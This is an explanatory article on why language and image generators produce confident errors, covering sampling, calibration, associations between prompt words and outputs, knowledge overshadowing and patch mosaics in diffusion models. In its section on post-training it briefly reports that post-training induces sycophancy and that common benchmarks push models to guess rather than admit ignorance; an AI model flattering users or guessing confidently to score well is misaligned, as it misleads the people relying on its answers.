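# Why generative models produce confident errors when they recombine what they learned

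## How a generative model produces an answer, and what counts as a confident error

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large body of examples and then produces new text, images or other data resembling them. On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three leading chatbots built on such models "What does PGGB stand for?", as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, which serves people in film and television, and "I don't know"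 would also have been acceptable.

The false answers are built from real material, since polynomial, Gaussian, gradient and bandwidth are common terms in statistics and growth-and-income funds exist. Claude's version does not fit the initials, because none of its words begins with B. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, records two more attempts by an earlier Claude model. One was the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, which is real but has different initials, and the other was a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist. Recombination means building an output from patterns learned in different training examples, whether the result is correct or false.

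### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them, that this token comes next. The software around the model picks one token from that distribution and appends it to the text. Then the computation runs again on the longer text, and so on until the answer ends. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

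p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The same scheme can produce pictures, because tokens can also represent an image as a sequence.

Suppose someone asks where an obscure learned society first met, and the model has so far written "The society held its first meeting in". The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity only five cities are possible.

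| Next token | Model's probability | With temperature 0.5 | With top-p 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Prague | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Berlin | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Paris | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |

Sampling means picking a token at random according to these probabilities. Using the unadjusted probabilities in the model's own column, the answer is Vienna 30% of the time and Prague 25% of the time. Developers usually adjust the probabilities first. A setting called temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, this squares the probabilities before rescaling, which favours the most probable token. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches a chosen share, here 0.7, and drops the rest. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst,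 2026) describes such settings as a trade-off between creativity and factual accuracy, with low temperatures being more cautious.

Lowering the temperature is a fair rule of thumb for caution, but it has limits. At a temperature near zero, the model in the example answers "Vienna" every time, even though "Vienna" is still a 30% guess. A user can easily mistake this repeatability for reliability. Extra detail misleads in a similar way. If the model adds "in 1887" with probability 0.5, the full claim sounds better informed, but its probability falls to 0.15.

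The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through an enormous quantity of text, and at each position the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of 0.30 gives a penalty of about 1.20, and 0.90 gives about 0.11. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research by Kalai and colleagues, points out that the model sees only examples of fluent language, with no statements labelled true or false. A true statement therefore gets a high probability only to the extent that the training text makes it a likely continuation.

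Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant through examples, ratings and rewards. The model learns to answer a question, where before it might well have continued with more questions, as a quiz sheet would. A guide for life scientists, *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, warns that post-training also induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks push it towards guessing. Post-training changes the probabilities a great deal, but the model still answers by predicting plausible continuations. It does not look up verified facts unless someone connects it to a source of them.

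### Why a model has to recombine

A program that only repeated stored sentences would never invent an acronym, but it would be nearly useless because there are far too many possible sentences to store. If each position in a 20-token sentence allowed just ten sensible continuations, there would be 10²⁰ such sentences. The pretraining data of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its full training text, contains about six trillion tokens, so it can include at most about one in 17 million of these sentences.

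Short, ordinary sentences are often missing from the training data too. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the six trillion tokens of OLMo 3's training data for 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers. They found no exact match for 1,174 of them.

Model output is new in much the same sense. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, compared the output of Pythia-12B, an older open model, with all 334 billion tokens of its training corpus. Only 8% of the two-token sequences in its output were absent from the corpus, but 93% of the ten-token sequences were. For text that people wrote after the corpus was complete, the figures were 5% and 98%. Both the model and human writers therefore mostly combine familiar short sequences in new ways, though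 the model copies longer sequences somewhat more often. The study counted only exact matches, and a new string of words can restate an old sentence, so these percentages are an upper limit on how much of the content is new.

Models do copy, mostly from passages that recur in their training data. Pythia, for example, reproduced a 64-token licence notice that occurs about 45,000 times in its training data. When Barmina and colleagues prompted three newer models with everyday sentences, fewer than 1% of the outputs contained a copied stretch of 50 tokens or more. With no prompt, 41% of OLMo 3's outputs did, and the longest copied passages were mostly coding exercises and code. All the models in both studies had only been pretrained, and post-trained assistants may copy more or less.

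To write anything else, a model has to generalise from parts that many examples share. This can fail, as it did in trigram models, the dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues give the example "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind", or "his mind" if the sentence begins with "He". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it gives the same probabilities for both sentences and will sometimes write that he was out of her mind. Every three-word stretch of that sentence is normal English, but the whole is wrong because the model joined the pieces on too small an overlap.

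Current models take account of far more of the preceding text and get the pronoun right. They can do so because pronoun agreement follows a rule that millions of sentences display. Similar rules also account for much of the correct new work that models produce by the same process, such as sentences nobody has written before, programs that run, and proofs that pass a computer proof checker. But no rule connects the name of a society to the city where it first met, so a model has either learned that particular fact or it has not. Kalai and colleagues prove that facts with little support in the training data cause errors even when the data contains no mistakes. When a model has not learned the city, it still follows the rules of grammar, which require a city's name at that point in the sentence, so it supplies one.

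### What counts as a hallucination

The result is usually called a hallucination, meaning a plausible output that is false or unsupported. For image models, the term means an output that could not occur in the real data. The Wikipedia article *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* includes a generated video of Scotland's Glenfinnan Viaduct that wrongly shows a second railway track and a second chimney on the steam engine.

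Researchers distinguish two kinds of hallucination. A faithfulness hallucination, which is nearly the same as an "intrinsic" one, contradicts the input that the model received. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a news article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts, as when a model names Charles Lindbergh as the first man on the Moon. The three PGGB answers are factuality hallucinations, since the question supplied no text to contradict.

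A summary can be unfaithful to its source but factually correct, as it would be if the article had wrongly printed 2018 and the summary said 2019. A reader needs only the source document to catch a faithfulness error, but needs outside knowledge to catch a factual one. Some additions are harder to classify. For example, a summary of the Ebola article might add that China has begun testing a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article neither supports nor refutes and which may be true. Some definitions count any such addition as a hallucination, while others count only false ones. Cossio rightly complains that these inconsistencies make measured hallucination rates hard to compare.

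Whether hallucinations are inevitable can depend on how they are defined. Cossio reports a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate. The proof assumes exactly one correct output for each input and treats any mismatch as a hallucination. It then uses a diagonal argument from the theory of computation to construct a set of correct answers that every version of the model fails to match on at least one input. OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "I don't know" counts as a hallucination only under the proof's definition. OpenAI's definition is more practical, since anyone who has to act on an answer will care about the difference between a wrong reply and no reply.

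The term "hallucination" has stuck despite criticism. According to Šekrst, it came to language models from computer vision, where researchers used it for distorted or invented elements in generated images, and some researchers consider it a misnomer because a human hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. A common alternative is "confabulation", which in psychology means filling a gap in memory with invented detail and no intent to deceive. This is arguably a closer fit. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, whose argument LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* summarises, prefer "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech indifferent to truth. That fits the pretraining objective fairly well, though post-training rewards correct answers to some extent.

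### Two meanings of confidence

A model's confidence can mean two things. One is the probability it assigns to an answer. For a one-word answer, we can read this off the distribution, as with Vienna's 0.30. It is harder to measure for longer answers, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

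Calibration is the match between such probabilities and how often the model is right. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, about 60% of the days given a 60% chance, and so on for every other figure. A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days will be wet. Similarly, a calibrated model can be wrong very often. On questions where its best answer has a probability of 30%, it will be wrong seven times in ten.

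Pretraining tends to produce calibration as a by-product. A model that was 70% confident on some class of questions but right on only 60% of them could reduce its training penalty by lowering those probabilities, so training tends to close the gap. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but that post-trained models were often overconfident.

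The other kind of confidence is the tone of the text, which doesn't show the 30% probability. The model writes "The society held its first meeting in Vienna," exactly as it would have at 99%. If the society in fact first met in Prague, the sentence is a confident error, meaning a hallucination presented without any sign of doubt, whatever probability the model gave it.

Part of the reason is probably that the people who wrote the training text mostly wrote down things they knew or had looked up, and seldom said how likely they were to be true. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a classical Chinese language model trained from scratch with no post-training. An internal signal of uncertainty grew stronger throughout training, but the model never expressed doubt in words. This is only one model in an unusual language, but the result suggests that models have to be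 taught to express doubt in post-training.

Post-training matches a model's wording to its internal confidence only imperfectly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked 13 models, including post-trained ones, to hedge when uncertain. They computed the average internal confidence behind each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely", by checking how often further samples contradicted the sentence. The averages for different phrases were close together and shifted between kinds of task. The ranking of phrases looked fairly stable across tasks only when it included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can therefore learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but rather little from which hedge it picks.

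Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage does not solve the problem. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. They found that token probabilities were the best calibrated, hedging phrases were worse, and stated percentages were the worst. Readers' interpretations add some distortion too. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest assurances.

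## How language models merge true statements into false ones

Current models would not write "he was out of her mind", as the trigram model did, but they make a similar mistake with facts. They can give an answer that fits most of the question very well even though one word in the question rules it out. Every part of the answer may be true on its own, and the error comes from how the model combined them.

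### Associations that add up

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, explain such errors by the associations between parts of a prompt and possible outputs. Their basic unit is the subsequence, which is any selection of tokens from the prompt in their original order. The tokens need not be adjacent, so "singer … York" is a subsequence of "The successful singer was born in New York". A subsequence that makes an output more likely is a trigger for it. The association between an output o and a subsequence s is

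Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o appears, given that s is in the prompt) / P(o appears) ]

Suppose "Elton John" appears in 1% of a model's outputs overall, but in 10% of outputs when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The ratio is 10, and the association is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. An association of zero means the phrase makes no difference, and a negative association means it makes the output less likely. Calculating the association exactly would require every prompt people might write, so researchers estimate it from samples.

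For a whole prompt, Sun and colleagues add up the associations of all its subsequences:

log P(o | prompt) = log P(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s)

The sum assumes that the subsequences occur independently, which they don't. "Lion", "King" and "Lion King" are all subsequences of the same prompt, so the formula counts much the same evidence three times. Sun and colleagues offer the formula as an intuitive picture rather than a rigorous account, which seems the right way to read it.

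In the main example, a model has to name a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but Elton John does not because he is English. The association values below are made up, and each name starts with a probability of 1%.

| | Elvis Crespo | Elton John |
|---|---|---|
| "successful singer … El" | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| "born in New York" | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.5 |
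| Probability | 7% | 12% |
| Extra sentence: "He never watched the Lion King" | 0 | 1.5 |
| New total | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| New probability | 7% | 55% |

When Sun and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that a man had never watched *The Lion King*, Olmo-7B, an open model, became more likely to output "Elton John". Mentioning the film makes that name more likely because Elton John composed songs for it, even though never having watched it hardly makes the man a better match for him.

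The same arithmetic also produces correct answers. If the association between "born in New York" and Crespo were 2.0, his total for the shorter prompt would be 3.0, the highest of the candidates. Whether the model gets the answer right therefore depends on the strength of a single association, which depends on training. In a simplified model of training, Sun and colleagues show that the correction to an association is limited by how often its trigger occurs, multiplied by the gap between the model's prediction and the data. For the same gap, the limit is a thousand times lower for a phrase that is a thousand times rarer. As a result, the words that should exclude a popular answer often have the weakest associations.

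The model gives the wrong answer with high probability when the wrong association is much stronger than the right one. If both associations are close to zero, the model chooses between them mostly at random, as tends to happen with facts that appear only once in the training data (singletons).

### Tracing an error back to its triggers

To find what triggers a particular hallucination, Sun and colleagues make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, then record how often the same hallucination returns. A search algorithm starts with single tokens, keeps the 20 most strongly associated with the hallucination, extends each by one more token, and repeats.

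In one test, researchers gave GPT-4o an arXiv link and asked it to summarise the paper without web search. The model instead described *Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization*, a famous paper with a different link. The algorithm traced the error to pieces of the link, including the first digits of the paper's number, which encode the date. *Adam* also comes from late 2014. When the researchers put a similar link after a sentence about a quirky cat in an enchanted garden, GPT-4o named *Adam* again.

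In a broader test, Sun and colleagues used prompts that had led models to invent code packages, scientific references and biographical details, among other things. They kept the half of each prompt that a tracing method had marked as most important and replaced the rest in four ways, one of which used random tokens. With the triggers from their own algorithm, the hallucination came back 46.5% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for the next best method, which selects tokens by the model's attention weights. On Olmo-7B, their algorithm reached 42.5% and the next best, a gradient-based method, reached 27.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm, because the score measures how well triggers reproduce an error across many prompts, which is what the algorithm searches for, while the older methods were designed to explain one output in one prompt.

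Evidence from the training data is more persuasive. Olmo's developers publish its training corpus, Dolma, so Sun and colleagues could calculate, for each trigger, what share of the documents containing it also contained the hallucinated output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the hallucination. Much of what looks like invention thus follows combinations that occur in the training text, used where they don't apply.

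### When a common fact overshadows a rarer one

One well-studied case is overshadowing, in which a common fact suppresses a less common one that shares much of its wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked Olmo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones in Dolma, the model's training corpus. The zero is surely an undercount, since the model's list also included Fei-Fei Li, but the imbalance is believable.

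A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), describes the problem more precisely. It considers two groups of true statements in the training data that share some wording but also contain distinguishing words that determine each group's answer. In the query "A famous singer in North Korea is", the shared wording is "A famous … in North Korea is" and the distinguishing word is "singer". The model answered "Kim Jong Un", which would have been a good answer for "politician", because its prediction depended almost entirely on the shared wording.

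Zhang and colleagues measure this effect by first checking how often the model gives the popular answer where it is correct, which they call the recall rate. They then check how often the model gives the same answer to the rarer prompt, where it is wrong. The relative hallucination rate R is the second figure divided by the first. If a model recalls the popular answer 90% of the time and wrongly gives it to 45% of the rarer prompts, R is 50%. The division matters because a popular fact is unlikely to overshadow a rarer one if the model has not learned it.

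Real text has too many ways to express a fact for an exact count, so the researchers trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens. They set the ratio of popular to less popular statements at 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1. The training data contained no false statements, and it did contain the rarer ones, so neither bad data nor missing data can account for the errors. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the popularity ratio P:

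R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

Here α and P_c are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Doubling the ratio therefore raises R by the same amount whether it goes from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. The same form also described how R varied with the number of parameters in the model and with relative length, which is the total number of tokens in the shared and distinguishing wording divided by the number in the distinguishing wording alone. For the North Korean query, the relative length is (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. The line can't continue forever, since a model cannot give the wrong answer more than 100% of the time.

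The 2024 experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on artificial facts, allow a rough check of the logarithmic law. On questions about where an event took place, Llama-2-7B had a relative hallucination rate of 51.2% at a ratio of 10:1 and 74.4% at 100:1. A logarithmic line through these two points predicts 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1, close to the measured rates of 59.4% and 67.8%. For GPT-J-6B, the same calculation overestimates the rates at 25:1 and 50:1 by seven and nine percentage points. In the later study, lines fitted on synthetic data predicted the rates of fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8%. The law is better described as a useful approximation.

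An example from GPT-4o also shows the effect of length. When Zhang and colleagues asked briefly about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the model gave it a 0% chance of being alive. When they described the contents of the box at greater length, with the cat still dead, the model answered 50%, as in the famous thought experiment about a live cat. This is only one example, but it illustrates how easily a familiar setting can outweigh a single word.

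### Giving the neglected word more weight

If overshadowing comes from neglect of the distinguishing words, a decoding method could try to restore their influence. CoDA, which Zhang and colleagues propose for this purpose, hides one word of the prompt at a time and compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without it. If the two distributions are suspiciously similar, the hidden word probably had too little effect. CoDA then scores each plausible next token by

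log p(token | full prompt) − log p(token | prompt without the word)

Suppose the full prompt gives "Kim" a probability of 0.40 and the name of a real singer 0.10. Without the word "singer" in the prompt, these become 0.50 and 0.01. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.8 for "Kim" and 10 for the real singer's name, so CoDA picks the real singer. It considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability, which keeps very improbable tokens from being chosen for a high ratio alone.

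On a test that asks for a well-known proverb with an unusual last word, CoDA raised Llama-2-7B's score from 28.8% to 41.9%. On questions about a passage where another name replaces the usual answer, the score rose from 8.5% to 26.8%. Mistral-7B's score rose from 21.6% to 49.5% on a synthetic overshadowing test. Despite these large gains, the models still failed more than half the time on all three tests. A method that samples several answers and picks the most consistent one lowered Llama's score on the synthetic test from 20.8% to 16.4%, as one would expect if most of the samples share the same popular error.

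### Whether larger models overshadow more

Overshadowing grows with model size, which is surprising because larger models are generally more accurate. The proposed explanation is that larger models generalise better, and so extend the dominant pattern to cases where it does not hold. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), a study of the internal circuits behind overshadowing, gives the same explanation.

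The evidence is weaker than the law suggests. The largest model in the 2025 experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the comparison mixed several families of models that differ in more than size. Within one family, Pythia, the 2024 experiments on synthetic data found these relative hallucination rates:

| Parameters | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
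| 410 million | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

The ratio of popular to rare facts matters much more than model size here. The average rises by less than five points while the model grows more than seventeenfold, and at a ratio of 100:1 the largest model does slightly better than the smallest.

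Larger models also learn more rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a finding by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on rare facts rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size within the BLOOM family. A larger model may therefore generalise a dominant pattern more readily and still make fewer errors overall, because it has learned strong associations for more of the exceptions.

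Tests on stronger models partly support this. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept multiple-choice questions and their correct answers fixed while changing how famous the wrong options were, as measured by Wikipedia page views. On questions that require several facts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 65.1% with randomly chosen wrong options and 58.7% when all the wrong options were more famous than the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 62.8% to 55.4%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. Two smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored only 45% and 41% with randomly chosen wrong options, but their scores did not fall when the wrong options were more famous.

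The study also reports a very strong correlation between wrong answers and the fame of the chosen option, which barely changes between Qwen models of 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. This stability is little evidence about the effect of model size, because when every wrong option is more famous than the right one, every error must select a more famous name. About 29% of the errors in this setting occurred on questions that the same model got right when the correct answer was the most famous option, which is a better sign that the models had some of the necessary knowledge.

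Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested a related kind of association by inventing 20,000 people and linking their surnames to attributes such as birth city. They varied how often the surname determined the attribute. As the link grew stronger, models recalled individual facts less accurately and less often declined to answer questions about people absent from their training data. Larger models did no better, although the largest tested had only a billion parameters.

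Their theoretical analysis helps explain why such errors are hard to remove. They prove, in a simplified setting, that a model must use these correlations to generalise well. A model that only memorises its examples would avoid the resulting errors, but it could answer almost nothing new. A surname that suggests Russia is useful evidence about an unfamiliar person's birthplace, and it misleads only when the person is an exception. Training can't remove the association without also losing the correct guesses.

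### A drift towards the better-known name

The studies so far mostly infer associations from inputs and outputs. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) examine the model's internal processing. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers at every token position. At each layer, the researchers convert the numbers at the answer position into the highest-scoring words. They change prompt tokens, measure how the answer's probability changes, and use the results to connect these words in a map.

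In one case, the prompt described Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist. Its phrases about founding several technology companies also fit the much better-known Elon Musk, and by the last layer the map centred on "Musk". The model gave "Elon Musk" a far higher probability than the correct name. The error closely resembles the Elvis Crespo case, but here the researchers could inspect the model's internal state as well as its answer.

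The tracing also shows at which layers an error develops. Given the word "bank" in a context that mentioned a river, the small model Qwen3-0.6B favoured words like "river" and "water" at layer 15. Later layers overrode this correct reading, favouring "money" and "finance" by layers 23 and 27, and the model answered in the financial sense.

Bhatia and colleagues give each layer a contextual alignment score, the share of the internal state's alignment that goes to words suited to the context. The last layer's score had a correlation of −0.863 with errors. A strong correlation is to be expected there, because the model computes its answer directly from that layer's state. The gradual shift through earlier layers is more informative. However, all the models had between 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and the timing of this shift may differ in models hundreds of times larger.

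### Errors on facts the model has learned

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues tested much stronger models on reasoning that conflicts with learned associations. Each of their 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two candidates, then added a fact that ruled one out. A typical question described a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The candidates were Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the correct answer was Witten.

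In separate conversations, the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate, such as whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics. This let them check whether a model that chose the wrong scientist could still give the facts needed to choose the right one.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Share of these with both facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 60.7% |
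| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 53.0% |

A model that guesses on two yes-or-no questions will get both right a quarter of the time, so the last column somewhat overstates what the models had learned. Gemini's low error rate is also hard to compare with the others because Gemini helped write the questions. Even so, missing knowledge doesn't easily explain many of the errors. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare the candidates well when given the facts, but they often failed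 to use the deciding fact when they had to retrieve it themselves.

More thinking cut the errors of Claude and DeepSeek by more than two-thirds, presumably because it let them recall the relevant facts before choosing. It helped GPT-5.2 only slightly and Gemini not at all.

The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the study's questions, and every model setting made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong on 8.2% of them and 13.5% of the others. This suggests that the errors don't come simply from a preference for famous names. One plausible reason is that models have learned more about famous people, including the facts that exclude them. A specific link, such as the one between Einstein and the Nobel Prize, probably misleads the model even though the word "never" should cancel it. Models also handled negation poorly in the 2024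 fine-tuning experiments, where Llama-2-7B had a relative hallucination rate of 72.7% even at the lowest imbalance tested.

Hu and colleagues found similar errors in everyday decisions. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because short distances are associated with walking, even though the car has to be there. On 500 questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

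Their mathematical explanation is less convincing than their experiments. It assumes that, once the prompt has brought up two candidates, the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative plausibility, so the model favors the more frequent association. This assumption leaves out most of what a good model does with a prompt. The researchers acknowledge that real models can use context, and say they could not observe the training data of the models they tested. Their results show that models fail to apply facts they can state, but not that frequency is always the reason.

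### Errors that associations do not explain

*Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that about 40% to 70% of models' wrong answers to factual questions named something more popular than the correct answer, and 20% to 40% named something that co-occurred more often with the names in the question. These shares may overstate the effect of popularity, since almost any wrong answer is more popular than the correct one when the correct one is obscure.

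Sun and colleagues fit many other causes into their framework, from outdated training data to questions about very rare facts. This breadth is also a weakness, because one can describe almost any error after the fact as a strong wrong association or a weak right one. Saying that no association was strong explains little about the invented meanings of PGGB. It is more useful to ask why the model answered at all, but Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude failures to abstain and fabrication caused by missing knowledge from their account.

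Miscounting letters is a different kind of error, because it doesn't involve a common fact overriding a rarer one. Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", even though the word is common. A model reads the word as one or more tokens, each usually covering several letters, so its input doesn't directly show the spelling. The model has to recover the letters from what it learned about those tokens and then count them, and it can make a mistake at either step.

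## How image models assemble new pictures from training fragments

Image generators became notorious for drawing hands with six fingers. Each finger may look natural even though the number is wrong. Most research into such errors concerns diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step.

### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, developers damage pictures on purpose. The training procedure adds random noise to an image and has a neural network predict the original. The amount of noise varies from barely visible to total:

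noisy image = √a × original image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a is 1 for an undamaged image and 0 for pure noise. The penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the original. Many originals could have produced the same noisy image, so the prediction with the lowest expected penalty is an average of them, weighted by how probable each one is.

This prediction also supplies the score function, which gives, for every pixel, the direction and size of the change that would make the noisy image more probable. Mathematically, it is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability:

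score = (√a × predicted original − noisy image) / (1 − a)

To generate a picture, a diffusion model starts with pure noise, computes the score, and moves every pixel a little in the direction the score gives. It repeats this at slightly lower noise levels until no noise remains. Unlike a language model, which adds one token at a time, it revises the whole picture at every step, sometimes over 1,000 steps.

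### Why a perfect score function would only copy

Suppose each image is a single pixel, and the training set contains two images, one black (−1) and one white (+1). At some point during generation, the pixel's value is 0.2, slightly closer to white. The ideal prediction depends on how much noise is left.

| a | Probability that the original was white | Ideal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64% | 0.28 |
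| 0.90 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | over 99.99% | 1.00 |

With a lot of noise, 0.2 is only weak evidence for white, so the prediction stays near grey. With little noise, a black original is very unlikely to have produced this value, so the prediction is white. The score moves the pixel towards white, which makes white even more probable at the next step.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) describes the same feedback for full-size images. The noisy picture moves towards the training image it most resembles, which increases the resemblance, until it becomes an exact copy. The ideal score always leads to a copy because it exactly reverses the noising process, which started only from the training images. A diffusion model can therefore make something new only if its network fails to learn the ideal score. Some trained models do copy, but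 most produce pictures that are new and sensible, so their networks must depart from the ideal score in a particular way.

### A mosaic of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli trace this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Locality means the score at a pixel depends only on a window of pixels around it. Translation equivariance means shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears.

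They then derived the best score that any network with these two limits could learn:

score at pixel x = Σ w(p) × (√a × centre of p − value at x) / (1 − a)

The sum runs over every patch p of the window's size, from any position in any training image. The weight w(p) is the probability that the window around x is a noisy version of that patch:

w(p) ∝ exp( −‖window around x − √a × p‖² / 2(1 − a) )

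The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the weights add up to one. The formula moves each pixel towards the value at the centre of the training patches that its surroundings most resemble. It is the ideal score with patches in place of whole images. Distant regions can end up with patches from different training pictures, but neighbouring regions have to fit together because their windows overlap. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

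The simplest example has a training set of one all-black and one all-white image, with windows of 3 × 3 pixels. An ideal model could produce only those two images, but the local formula produces any image in which every pixel has the majority colour of its window. A lone black pixel on white breaks this rule, but stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy it. If its opposite edges are joined, an image 32 pixels wide can have about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes alone.

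The theory can also predict individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the results, using small images of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was about 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-predicted network on each dataset, though their detailed results for particular networks go down to 0.89. The formula needs no training, but it needs one measurement from the trained network, the size of the window at each noise level.

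That window shrinks during generation, from much of the picture at first, when the network lays down coarse shapes, to less than about five pixels near the end. Kamb and Ganguli use this to explain the extra limbs. Their networks sometimes generated trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same faulty garments from the same noise. Because the window is so small, one part of the picture develops into a leg without information about how many legs are forming elsewhere.

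The trigram model that wrote "he was out of her mind" failed in much the same way, by joining pieces that overlapped too little. A mosaic works well for grass or the weave of a shirt, where everything that makes the picture right fits inside a window, but it fails for features that depend on the whole picture, such as the number of legs.

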